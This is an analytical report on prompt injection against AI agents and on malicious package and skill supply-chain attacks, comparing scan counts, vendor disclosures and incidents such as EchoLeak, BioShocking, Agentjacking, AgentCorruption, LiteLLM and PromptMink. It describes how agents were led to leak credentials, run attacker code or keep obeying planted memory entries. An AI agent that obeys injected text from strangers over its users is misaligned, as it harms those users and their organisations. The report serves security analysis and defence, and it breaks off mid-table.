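Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42's list also includes that site. Another page contained a request for a secret key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Its author may have been trying to stop contestants from using AI rather than to steal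 anything.

Sewani argues that similar wording on different sites points to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". This is weak evidence, because Forcepoint found the pages by searching for four stock phrases, which anyone can copy. Khodayari and colleagues found no sign of coordination in their data, even though 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

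Much of the disagreement comes from how each company grades an attack. Unit 42 grades it by the harm it would do if it worked, so it rates a hidden request to delete a database "critical". Google also considers how likely the attack is to work, so it compares the crude file-deletion attempts it found to pranks. Unit 42's approach makes sense for deciding what an agent should be able to access, while Google's is better for judging how much harm these pages are doing now.

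The two companies may also have looked at different parts of the web. Command injections made up about 1% of the cases that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, compared with Unit 42's 14.2% for data destruction. The results also depend on how injection is defined. Unit 42's article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples in it, which would count as an injection under a broad enough definition.

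All three companies have a commercial interest in how dangerous the web appears to be for AI agents. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell products that block these pages, and they promote those products in their reports. Google sells AI agents, so it benefits if people think the web is safe for agents.

The threat may have grown since these scans. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. Such tools could give unskilled attackers the advanced methods that were largely missing from Google's data.

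### Counts of malicious packages

The numbers for packages are much larger. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* gives a total of 1,233,219 malicious packages since 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that Sonatype found 454,648 of them in 2025, or more than 1,200 a day. Sonatype sells a firewall that blocks such packages.

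But a package counted as "malicious" in these scans may not contain malware. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a flood of npm packages that Amazon's cloud business investigated in late 2025. People had generated them automatically to collect cryptocurrency from a scheme that rewards open-source developers. The packages cluttered the registry but contained no overtly malicious code, so the only harm to an agent that installed one would probably have been a useless dependency.

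If Sonatype's figure for 2025 includes these packages, they make up about a third of it. Sonatype's count for the first quarter of 2026 is much lower, at about 46 malicious npm packages a day, with PyPI accounting for 18% of the total across registries. Attackers may have become less active, but a few large batches of junk packages may also have inflated the 2025 figure.

The same problem affects OSV, a widely used public database of malware advisories. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains*, the security vendor Endor Labs found that more than 90% of OSV's malware advisories dated from 2025. AWS had obtained a separate malware identifier for each junk package it reported, so this one campaign could explain much of the surge.

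The number of malicious packages also does not show how many people installed them. A fake package that nobody downloads counts the same as a hijacked package with millions of users. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate by Wiz Research that malicious versions of two popular npm packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. That estimate is a better indication of harm than Sonatype's total of a million packages.

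### Counts of malicious skills

Registries for agent skills are newer, and the counts differ even more. Much of the attention has gone to ClawHub, a registry for users of the OpenClaw assistant. The security company Koi (2026) first found 341 malicious skills there, and 824 by mid-February. OpenSourceMalware, which publishes records of such threats, counted 386 in a single group controlled from the same server. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and stole passwords and keys.

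Academic researchers have searched more widely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected skills from two other registries in January 2026. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake keys, reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a detection tool of the same name to seven registries. The tool flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious.

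| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

Koi's share is much higher partly because it examined the registry where attackers were uploading large numbers of malicious skills at the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues finished collecting skills in January, and most of those uploads came at the very end of the month or later. They also counted a skill as malicious only if running it produced evidence, which excludes careless code but could miss malware that waits longer than their 60-second limit.

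Estimates of the malicious share of ClawHub also differ. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes Cisco as saying that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi counted over 10,700 in total when it reported a similar number of malicious ones. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender analysis of early skills, which estimated that about 17% were malicious.

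Snyk (2026), which sells security tools for developers, reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and a critical security flaw in 13%. Neither figure measures the share of skills that attackers wrote. A skill can have a critical flaw because its author made a mistake, and injections are hard to distinguish from normal content because skills consist largely of instructions to a model.

A few attackers account for many of the confirmed cases. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their confirmed cases to a single actor who impersonated well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also finds that many of the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns, most of them ordinary supply-chain attacks in a new format. The counts therefore depend heavily on how many copies a few attackers uploaded.

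Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which one attacker used both packages and skills. Zenity sells security for AI agents. The attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July 2026, and researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Related skills that stole the same kinds of credentials stayed on another registry, skills.sh, for about three weeks and appeared on its list of trending skills. This suggests PyPI's community was much better at catching malware than the newer registry's.

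By early August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for these skills. That count can include many installs by one user and began while the skills were still harmless, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Zenity Labs saw the malware collect credentials in its own tests, but does not know how many people it affected. The hosting companies removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them.

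### What each method can see

None of these web scans identified a victim, but there is direct evidence of harm from malicious packages. For example, researchers saw the Ultralytics malware send out stolen settings. The evidence differs partly because the two kinds of attack leave different traces.

A malicious package leaves a copy in the registry, download records, and connections to the attacker's server, and security software may detect it on the victim's machine. A web archive contains only the page that carries a prompt injection. Evidence that an agent obeyed the injection would be in that agent's log, where the harmful step might look like any other action the agent took for its user.

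Scans of the public web may also miss the most dangerous injections. An attacker who wants one company's keys could put an injection in an email or a bug report, and Common Crawl doesn't include inboxes or private repositories. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website could also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Searching for stock phrases also biases the results, because careful attackers can avoid those phrases. The tampered projects that Bagmar and Saraf tested simply named the wrong package or registry, and a phrase search would have missed them. So the injections found in these scans may be crude partly because of how researchers searched for them.

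Researchers also miss sophisticated packages. AWS describes attackers who split malicious code among several harmless-looking packages, or write code that stays inactive until it detects a real developer's computer. AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* notes that registries often remove malicious packages only after developers have downloaded them. The counts could therefore understate serious malware, even though junk inflates the overall total.

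Still, some of the gap between web injections and malicious packages is probably real. Attackers already make money from packages, which work even if no model follows injected instructions, and Google notes that criminals weigh costs against benefits. If planting instructions on ordinary websites had been a profitable way to steal keys, Khodayari and colleagues should have found more than four requests for secrets, even with a simple phrase search.

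The scans are fairly good evidence that mass attacks through public web pages were rare up to early 2026, but poor evidence about injections aimed at a particular person or company. To measure those, the companies that run agents would have to search their own logs for cases where an agent followed a stranger's instructions.

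## Researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection on shipped products

Security researchers attack shipped products to find out whether prompt injection works on them, which scans of public web pages can't show. They normally report a successful attack to the vendor privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to respond. Many work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, so they have a reason to pick dramatic examples. But they also name the product and show a result, which the vendor can dispute.

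### Data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. It searches them for relevant text and adds the results to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The results can include an email from a stranger, so anyone who knows an employee's address can try to get text into the prompt.

Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. They named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context. Copilot fills this context with material that seems relevant to the employee's question, some of which may be confidential, though the context holds much less than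 the employee has permission to open.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email got past several of Microsoft's defenses against this kind of attack, including a classifier for injected instructions and a filter that removes links.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data". This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with Copilot in the role of the compiler.

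Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on June 11. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities and has a "critical" severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to install anything, because Microsoft made the fix on its own side.

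Only the researchers are known to have used EchoLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that no bad actors accessed sensitive user data. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it is well placed to check this, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a real product, though no victims are known.

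Aim Labs also described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI system, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Those attacks leaked data only when someone clicked a link, a step that EchoLeak removed. Willison attributed EchoLeak, like the earlier attacks, to the "lethal trifecta".

### Login details copied by AI browsers

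An AI browser can click, type and move between websites for its user. In agent mode, it can also use sites where the user is already signed in (The Hacker News, *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials*, 2026). An ordinary browser stops code on one site from reading the user's data on another. This protection does little against a prompt-injected agent, which can open both sites just as the user could.

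LayerX, a browser security company, published BioShocking, an attack on AI browser agents, on June 29, 2026. A web page drew the agent into a fictional game in which the usual rules didn't seem to apply, and the agent then copied login details from a file and passed them to the attacker. The attack worked on all six products tested: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser.

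In its summary of the research, LayerX goes further than this result and asserts that an attacker can get an AI browser to carry out any instruction, including system commands. But according to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*, the researchers used a plaintext file in a controlled test environment. TweakTown adds that the same technique could direct an agent to open tabs, signed-in accounts or a company's internal tools. That worry is reasonable, since the agent can reach all of these. Still, an agent might be more likely to refuse to open its user's bank account than to refuse to copy a text file, and the file test doesn't show whether it would.

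LayerX's success against all six products is less surprising given the Gray Swan competition, in which determined attackers beat each of the 13 models at least once, even though most of their attempts failed. LayerX could refine its page until it worked, so its result shows that all six products had the weakness, but not how often a typical malicious page would succeed.

LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and their responses varied widely. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists Atlas as fixed after a disclosure on October 30. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* says that Perplexity declined to act and that the three smaller vendors did not respond. Anthropic tried to patch its extension, but LayerX says the patch didn't work. By LayerX's account, five of the six products still had no working fix when it published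 the attack, at least five months after it notified their makers. These reports describe LayerX's own tests and name no victims.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5, which resisted every attack in the company's browser tests, so the Claude extension may now resist injections better than it did in LayerX's test. It may still fail on this page if Anthropic's scenarios included nothing similar.

### Code execution through fake error reports

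Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A website submits its reports using a key that is publicly visible in the site's code. Anyone can use the key to submit reports, but not to read existing ones. This design was sensible when only people read the reports, because a fake one could do little more than waste a programmer's time. Some developers now connect Sentry to a coding agent, which reads the same reports and can also run commands.

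In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described an attack that used this connection. The researchers submitted fake reports with text that looked like Sentry's own advice, and agents followed it when a developer asked them to fix the error. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attacker's code ran on the developer's machine with all of the developer's privileges, even when the agents had instructions to ignore such text.

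According to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity company, the code could reach credentials for cloud services, source code and computing clusters, while the developer saw only harmless-looking diagnostic output. The injected text only had to get the agent to fetch a package from npm through the normal channels, and the package could then carry out the rest of the attack. Security software had little to detect because the developer's own agent was using permitted tools in permitted ways.

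Tenet Security found 2,388 exposed organizations and says that more than 100 agents acted on its reports. Dividing the second number by the first would not give a success rate, because several of the agents that ran the code could belong to one organization. The researchers also used only Sentry's public interfaces to find the exposed organizations. An outsider can learn from these that a company accepts reports from anyone, but presumably not whether it has an agent that reads them.

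Some of the agents that ran the code were at real organizations, including a Fortune 500 company, so this is stronger evidence than a test on the researchers' own computers. HEAL Security says the code identified itself as a security scan and sent back only limited information about what it could have reached. A criminal who sent the same kind of report could have taken the credentials.

HEAL Security also reports an overall success rate of about 85% across leading coding agents. That is far above the average for coding scenarios in the Gray Swan competition, where most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. The competition average includes many attack ideas that failed, while Tenet Security measured an attack it had already gotten to work. Perhaps most importantly, the developer had asked the agent to fix the error that the fake report described, so following the report's advice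 looked like part of the job.

The result is harder to reconcile with Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, in which every agent ignored a misleading error message. That message came from a program's output, whereas Tenet Security's text came through a service the developer had deliberately connected, and it resembled that service's normal guidance. Agents may trust text more when it comes from a tool their user has set up, even if strangers can write to that tool.

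Sentry responded by filtering particular strings used in the attack but conceded that it had no real technical defense against the underlying problem. The filter stops copies of the published attack, but an attacker can change the wording. Sentry's position is understandable, since any service that accepts text from strangers, such as a support inbox, could carry an injection to an agent. Someone has to limit what the agent does with that text, which is easier for the agent's maker or owner than for Sentry.

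Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* attributes the name "Agentjacking" and the description of it as a new class of attack to the researchers. The attack uses ordinary indirect prompt injection. Tenet Security identified a widely used channel for it and provided evidence that agents at real companies act on the injected instructions.

### From one cloud agent to every agent in the account

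Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform where AWS customers run their own agents. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which is meant to isolate it from the others. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack called AgentCorruption that bypassed this isolation.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AgentCorruption* that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its temporary AWS credentials with a single message and use them on their own computer. The agent's role, the set of permissions that AWS attaches to it, determined what the credentials allowed. The default role covered the customer's other AgentCore agents in the same region too (a region is AWS's term for a group of data centers in one area).

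With these permissions, the researchers could download the source code of other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored keys to outside services. They could also call internal agents that the customer had never meant to make public. A simple customer service bot could therefore expose a company's internal finance agent, even if the two were unrelated.

The researchers also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory that made those agents keep taking instructions from an outside page. Cornelißen considers this the most unpleasant part, because stolen credentials expire within hours while a planted memory stays. A company that replaced its credentials after such an attack would still have to inspect every agent's memory.

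The test is limited evidence about agents that read strangers' web pages, for two reasons. First, the attacker messaged the agent directly, so the test did not cover indirect injection. An agent that obeyed the same request on a web page would have had the same credentials to give away, but the test doesn't show that it would obey. Second, only the platform was a shipped product. The researchers built the agent themselves from a standard toolkit with a tool for web requests, and a company's own agent might have had fewer tools or refused the request.

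Zenity Labs argues that the choice of tool hardly matters, because "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". Anything in the agent that could send network traffic could request the credentials. If so, a malicious package among the agent's dependencies could also have requested them, without manipulating the model. Because the default role was so broad, one such package in a minor agent would then have given an attacker access to all the other agents.

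AWS took several months to change this. Zenity Labs reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12, 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to obtain, and new agents have had that protection by default since. AWS closed the first report as "informative" in April. The default role was unchanged on June 22. By September 29, AWS had removed the role's permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets, and had narrowed others. Zenity Labs doesn't know the exact date of this change.

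AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". This is partly fair, because customers could always write a narrower role, which would have confined an attack to one agent. But AgentCore's starter toolkit, which Unit 42 had examined earlier, automatically creates a role along with the agent's memory and other resources, and a developer trying out the platform would probably keep that role. AWS's later changes also suggest that agents did not need such broad access to work.

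AWS responded to a report of attacks on its Bedrock agents by pointing to a built-in filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 confirmed that the filter could stop all the attacks it had run on a demonstration application. Customers who use the filter therefore have more protection than the demonstration alone suggests. However, the EchoLeak email got past a classifier that Microsoft had built for the same purpose.

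Nobody has publicly reported an attack on an AWS customer by this route.

### Permissions and the size of the harm

In each of these cases, a model acted on text from someone who had no right to instruct it. The results ranged from one leaked file to access to a group of agents because the products gave their models different tools and permissions. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, the worst possible result for models that only summarized pages was a distorted summary.

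The last column of the table is an estimate of what the same failure could have done if the product had lacked the access listed in the second column.

| Product | Access that made the harm possible | Harm shown | Likely harm without that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Company data, and a way to send it out | Theft of data in the model's context | A misleading answer to an employee |
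| AI browsers | Freedom to open other pages and pass on their contents | Login details copied to an attacker | A false account of one page |
| Coding agents connected to Sentry | A command line with the developer's privileges | Attacker's code on the developer's machine | Bad advice on how to fix an error |
| Agents on AgentCore | A default role that covered the whole region | Access to other agents' code, conversations and keys | Loss of what one agent could reach |

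The severity of a flaw can depend on a single setting. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack used a forged click rather than injected text, but permissions affected it in the same way. Manifold Security rated the flaw "high" by default and "critical" if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude read the data silently.

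Access is easier to remove from some products than from others. AWS could easily narrow its default role, because a customer service bot doesn't need to read another agent's conversations. Copilot, by contrast, needs a company's emails and documents to be useful. Its designers can restrict how data leaves, but they can't take away the private data or keep out every stranger's email. A coding agent usually needs a command line, but it can often work in a sandbox that contains none of the developer's keys.

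The demonstrations cover the four consequences unevenly. The attacks on browsers, coding agents and AgentCore exposed credentials, and Tenet Security's attack is a clear case of arbitrary code execution. Zenity Labs came closest to downstream damage, since its attack spread from one agent to others and to their users' conversations. None of the researchers set out to waste computation, perhaps because running up a large bill is less impressive than stealing credentials.

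### Severity, frequency and real use

A severity score such as EchoLeak's 9.3 rates how much damage an attack could do and how easily someone could carry it out. It does not measure how much damage has occurred or predict how many people will attempt the attack. Microsoft could therefore rate the flaw as critical and also state that no attacker had used it to reach sensitive data. The lack of victims does not show that a future attack would be harmless.

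Vendors' objections to these claims are partly about responsibility. When AWS calls a behavior documented, it means that customers had the information they needed to protect themselves. Node.js takes a similar position on malicious packages. Both can be right about the limits of what they promise, but the owner of an agent that leaks its keys loses them either way, so a vendor's classification of a behavior is a poor guide to what an agent should be able to access.

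Published demonstrations are also a selected sample, because researchers seldom report failed attacks, and companies that sell protection have even less reason to do so. One success proves that a path exists from a stranger's text to a user's data, but it doesn't show how often attempts would succeed. Of the four main disclosures, only Tenet Security's includes an overall success rate. The laboratory experiments are much better evidence of success rates, despite their artificial settings.

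The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because such thefts are hard to notice. Criminals can also learn from what researchers publish. At Cline, an attacker exploited a weakness in the company's automated systems after a researcher disclosed it.

Prompt injection flaws can also take longer to fix than malicious packages take to remove. Microsoft needed about four months to patch EchoLeak, and AWS narrowed its default role between five and nine months after the report. Registries often remove a malicious package within hours, because they only have to delete a file, while a vendor has to change a product without breaking it for customers. But few people know about a privately reported flaw while the vendor works on it, whereas a malicious package can harm people from the moment someone uploads it.

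## Incident reports of compromised packages

Unlike those demonstrations, compromised packages have led to known thefts by criminals. In 2026, attackers took over software that many organizations already used and stole data from several of them, including the European Commission. Victims, registries and security companies have published detailed accounts of these attacks.

In some of these incidents, an AI agent may have chosen the compromised package. In others, the package was part of the software that agents run on, or no agent was involved. News reports often don't distinguish between these cases, so agents can get the blame for attacks that would have worked without them.

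### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an Aqua Security tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in their build pipelines, so anyone who controls Trivy can try to read the secrets of every pipeline that runs it.

According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow to steal an access token from Trivy's GitHub project about three weeks before the main attack. Aqua disclosed a breach on March 1 and replaced its credentials over a few days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used a token that still worked during that time to copy the new secrets.

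On March 19, the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, released a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags for the component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. A tag is a label that a project's owner can move to different code, so a pipeline set to use the same version as the day before could download the attackers' code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that this code searched the pipeline's memory and files for credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's.

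TeamPCP then used the stolen credentials to attack other projects. By March 20, it was spreading a worm through npm. The worm stole publishing tokens, looked up which packages each token could release, and published infected versions of them. Datadog lists 47 packages from this stage. On March 22, the group was also distributing a script that wiped certain systems if they appeared to be in Iran. It compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, on March 23 and LiteLLM the next day.

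LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many AI model providers through one interface. Researchers at Sonatype, quoted by Help Net Security, point out that LiteLLM often has access to the keys for all of these providers. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline as a security check. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives this as the likely origin of the compromised releases, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes them to a token exposed through Trivy. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* adds that the pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy.

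### What the LiteLLM malware did

The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Datadog found that both collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from build pipelines. Both versions also installed a program that regularly checked for further code to run. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers managed together), the malware tried to spread to the rest of the cluster.

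The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the package's proxy component. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI's summary that the malware ran on installation is a slight simplification.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* puts the quarantine at 11:25. The security company Integrity360 (2026) puts it at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload, while Xygeni reports an exposure of about five and a half hours.

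Some of these sources measure different things. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00. Xygeni's figure runs until the deletion, although a quarantine already blocks new downloads. Integrity360's time is for the quarantine itself, so this difference doesn't explain it. The shorter figure is probably right, because Dholakia and Jaff run LiteLLM and their team dealt with PyPI directly. Still, anyone who installed LiteLLM that day should check which version they got.

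InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of the malicious versions in that time, and BestHub gives 46,996. InfoQ also reports that LiteLLM gets about 3 million downloads a day, or about 96,000 in 46 minutes, so roughly half of the downloads in that period may have been of a malicious version.

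Many who received the malicious versions may not have known they used LiteLLM. BestHub counts 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them accepted those versions. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until it crashed McMahon's computer. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have stayed available for much longer. BestHub reports that McMahon then used Claude Code to work out within two minutes what the malware did. The attackers also tried to slow the response. According to Integrity360, they flooded the public report of the attack with spam and used a hijacked maintainer account to close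 it.

LiteLLM tightened its security after March, but on October 21 its release pipeline published another compromised version. Jensen and Wang acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the earlier changes did not prevent this. The pipeline sent the October version to LiteLLM's container registries as well as PyPI, so using a Docker image was no longer a reliable way to avoid the malware.

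### The European Commission and other victims

The best-documented damage from the March attacks came from Trivy rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, investigated a breach of the cloud account behind many of the European Commission's public websites. It found that attackers had obtained a key to the account on March 19, five days before the malicious versions of LiteLLM existed.

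CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the key was taken through Trivy because the dates match, the malicious version searched for this type of key, and the Commission was using a compromised version at the time, which it had received through normal software updates. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is much stronger than evidence that a victim merely had the package installed.

The attackers used the key to search for more secrets. They also created a new key for an existing user, apparently to avoid detection. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on March 24 and shut them out the next day. By then, the attackers had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed. The data came from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies.

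ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money from companies by threatening to publish their data, released the files on March 28. The release included names, usernames and email addresses, along with nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing emails. Most of the emails were automated notifications with little content, but some may have included messages from members of the public. The stolen key could also have let the attackers into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they did this. The websites kept running normally.

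*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes another breach through Trivy, at the Swiss sports technology company Sportradar. The breach exposed the personal information of about 26,000 users and records on 23,169 athletes. The attackers also obtained 328 pairs of keys and secrets for Sportradar's platform, which could put its business partners at risk.

The AI recruiting company Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, has confirmed an intrusion through LiteLLM. According to Hartman, the breach exposed customer data and contractors' identity documents, including passports and video interviews, and may affect more than 30,000 contractors. An extortion group published samples of the data, and a law firm began investigating a possible class action. Hartman places the breach within the wider TeamPCP campaign but does not trace the steps from a package to the stolen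 data. The public evidence about the route is therefore weaker than for the Commission breach, for which CERT-EU published a dated timeline.

Estimates for the whole campaign are much less precise. In early April, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments. Hartman also relays an estimate that attackers took data from about 500,000 machines. In August, the security company CloudSEK gave a figure of more than 2,100 organizations, which covers possible exposure rather than confirmed compromise. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

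The full damage may never be clear. Google researchers warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be in circulation. If a criminal buys one and uses it a year later, the victim may have no way to connect the attack to a package it briefly installed in March.

### PromptMink

AI agents were more directly involved in a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a change made on February 28 to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program. The change added a bait package for working with the Solana blockchain, and the record of the change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

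The bait package contained useful functions and no malicious code. But it depended on another package, supposedly for validating data, which searched the computer for secrets and sent them to the attackers. The Hacker News (2026) describes the same chain, from the trading agent to the bait package to the malware.

Shorter accounts tend to leave out the bait package. Pezo's introduction describes an agent adding the malicious package, although the later analysis shows that the agent's change added only the bait. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, says the case demonstrates "direct harm" from AI-assisted programming. Pezo shows that the malware could give attackers access to users' wallets, but does not show that they took money from anyone.

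The PromptMink bait would have been hard for an agent to recognize. Its name was not a misspelling, and it came from npm's own registry. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, Opus 4.8 caught a malicious package by unpacking it and reading its code. The same check on the PromptMink bait would have found only working code, unless the agent also checked the bait's dependencies. npm's new block on install scripts would not have been enough to stop the attack either.

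Separating the bait from the malware also let the attackers replace a malicious package without losing any reputation the bait had built up. After npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, they uploaded the same code under a new name on the same day and changed the bait to use it. Pezo counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

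Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets, partly because the README files advertise so heavily how well the packages work. Attackers can also test a README on a model before publishing it, which they can't easily do with human developers. Pezo's suspicion is plausible, since the experiments with malicious skills showed that documentation can influence what an agent installs.

ReversingLabs also believes that the campaign deceived agents more successfully than people, but there is little published evidence for this. Besides openpaw-graveyard, Pezo found one post on Moltbook, a site where AI agents talk to each other, in which a bot described using the bait package. An attacker could have written the post to advertise the package. People who installed the package by hand would have had little reason to announce it.

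Even in the case of openpaw-graveyard, Claude may not have chosen the package. A co-author label shows that the model helped with the change, but the developer could have found the package and asked Claude to use it.

### The agent-framework releases

Microsoft Agent Framework is a toolkit for building AI agents. On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorized versions of its main Python package, agent-framework, to PyPI. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirms on Microsoft's behalf that both versions contained code that steals credentials. The project's other Python packages were not affected.

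A malicious release of agent-framework, version 1.26.1, appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the company's scanner flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI stopped offering that version, but the attacker could still publish and at 21:08 uploaded version 1.26.2, which contained the same malware under different file names. SafeDep flagged this version within four minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that both versions were gone by about 21:20.

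As in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started. It searched files and the settings of other running programs for passwords and keys, including keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also tried to obtain new temporary credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) cites the security company JFrog's finding that one type of credential request contained an error and would have failed.

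The number of thefts in this incident has an unusually clear upper limit, because the attacker collected the stolen data through a free public service that accepts at most 100 messages per address. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the service captured no more than 50. Since one machine could send several messages, the data probably came from fewer than 50 machines. But each message could contain several working keys, and a single key may give access to a whole company's cloud account.

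The limit is consistent with how little time the attacker had. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 180 in 45 minutes, and some of those would have been for older, safe versions.

Microsoft has not explained how the attacker gained access. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack had permission to publish agent-framework and five related packages. The account is an obvious suspect, but PyPI does not reveal who uploads a file. As in the Ultralytics attack, the malicious code never appeared in the project's public repository, but Microsoft took the repository offline as a precaution. It was still unavailable on November 25.

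Microsoft advises users to stay on version 1.26.0 for now. SafeDep warned on November 18 that this did not fully protect them, because a fresh installation of that version would accept new releases of four packages that the suspicious account could also publish. None of the four had received a new release since the account was created.

### Three roles for agents

The table shows what agents had to do with each incident and how good the evidence is.

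| Incident | Role of agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
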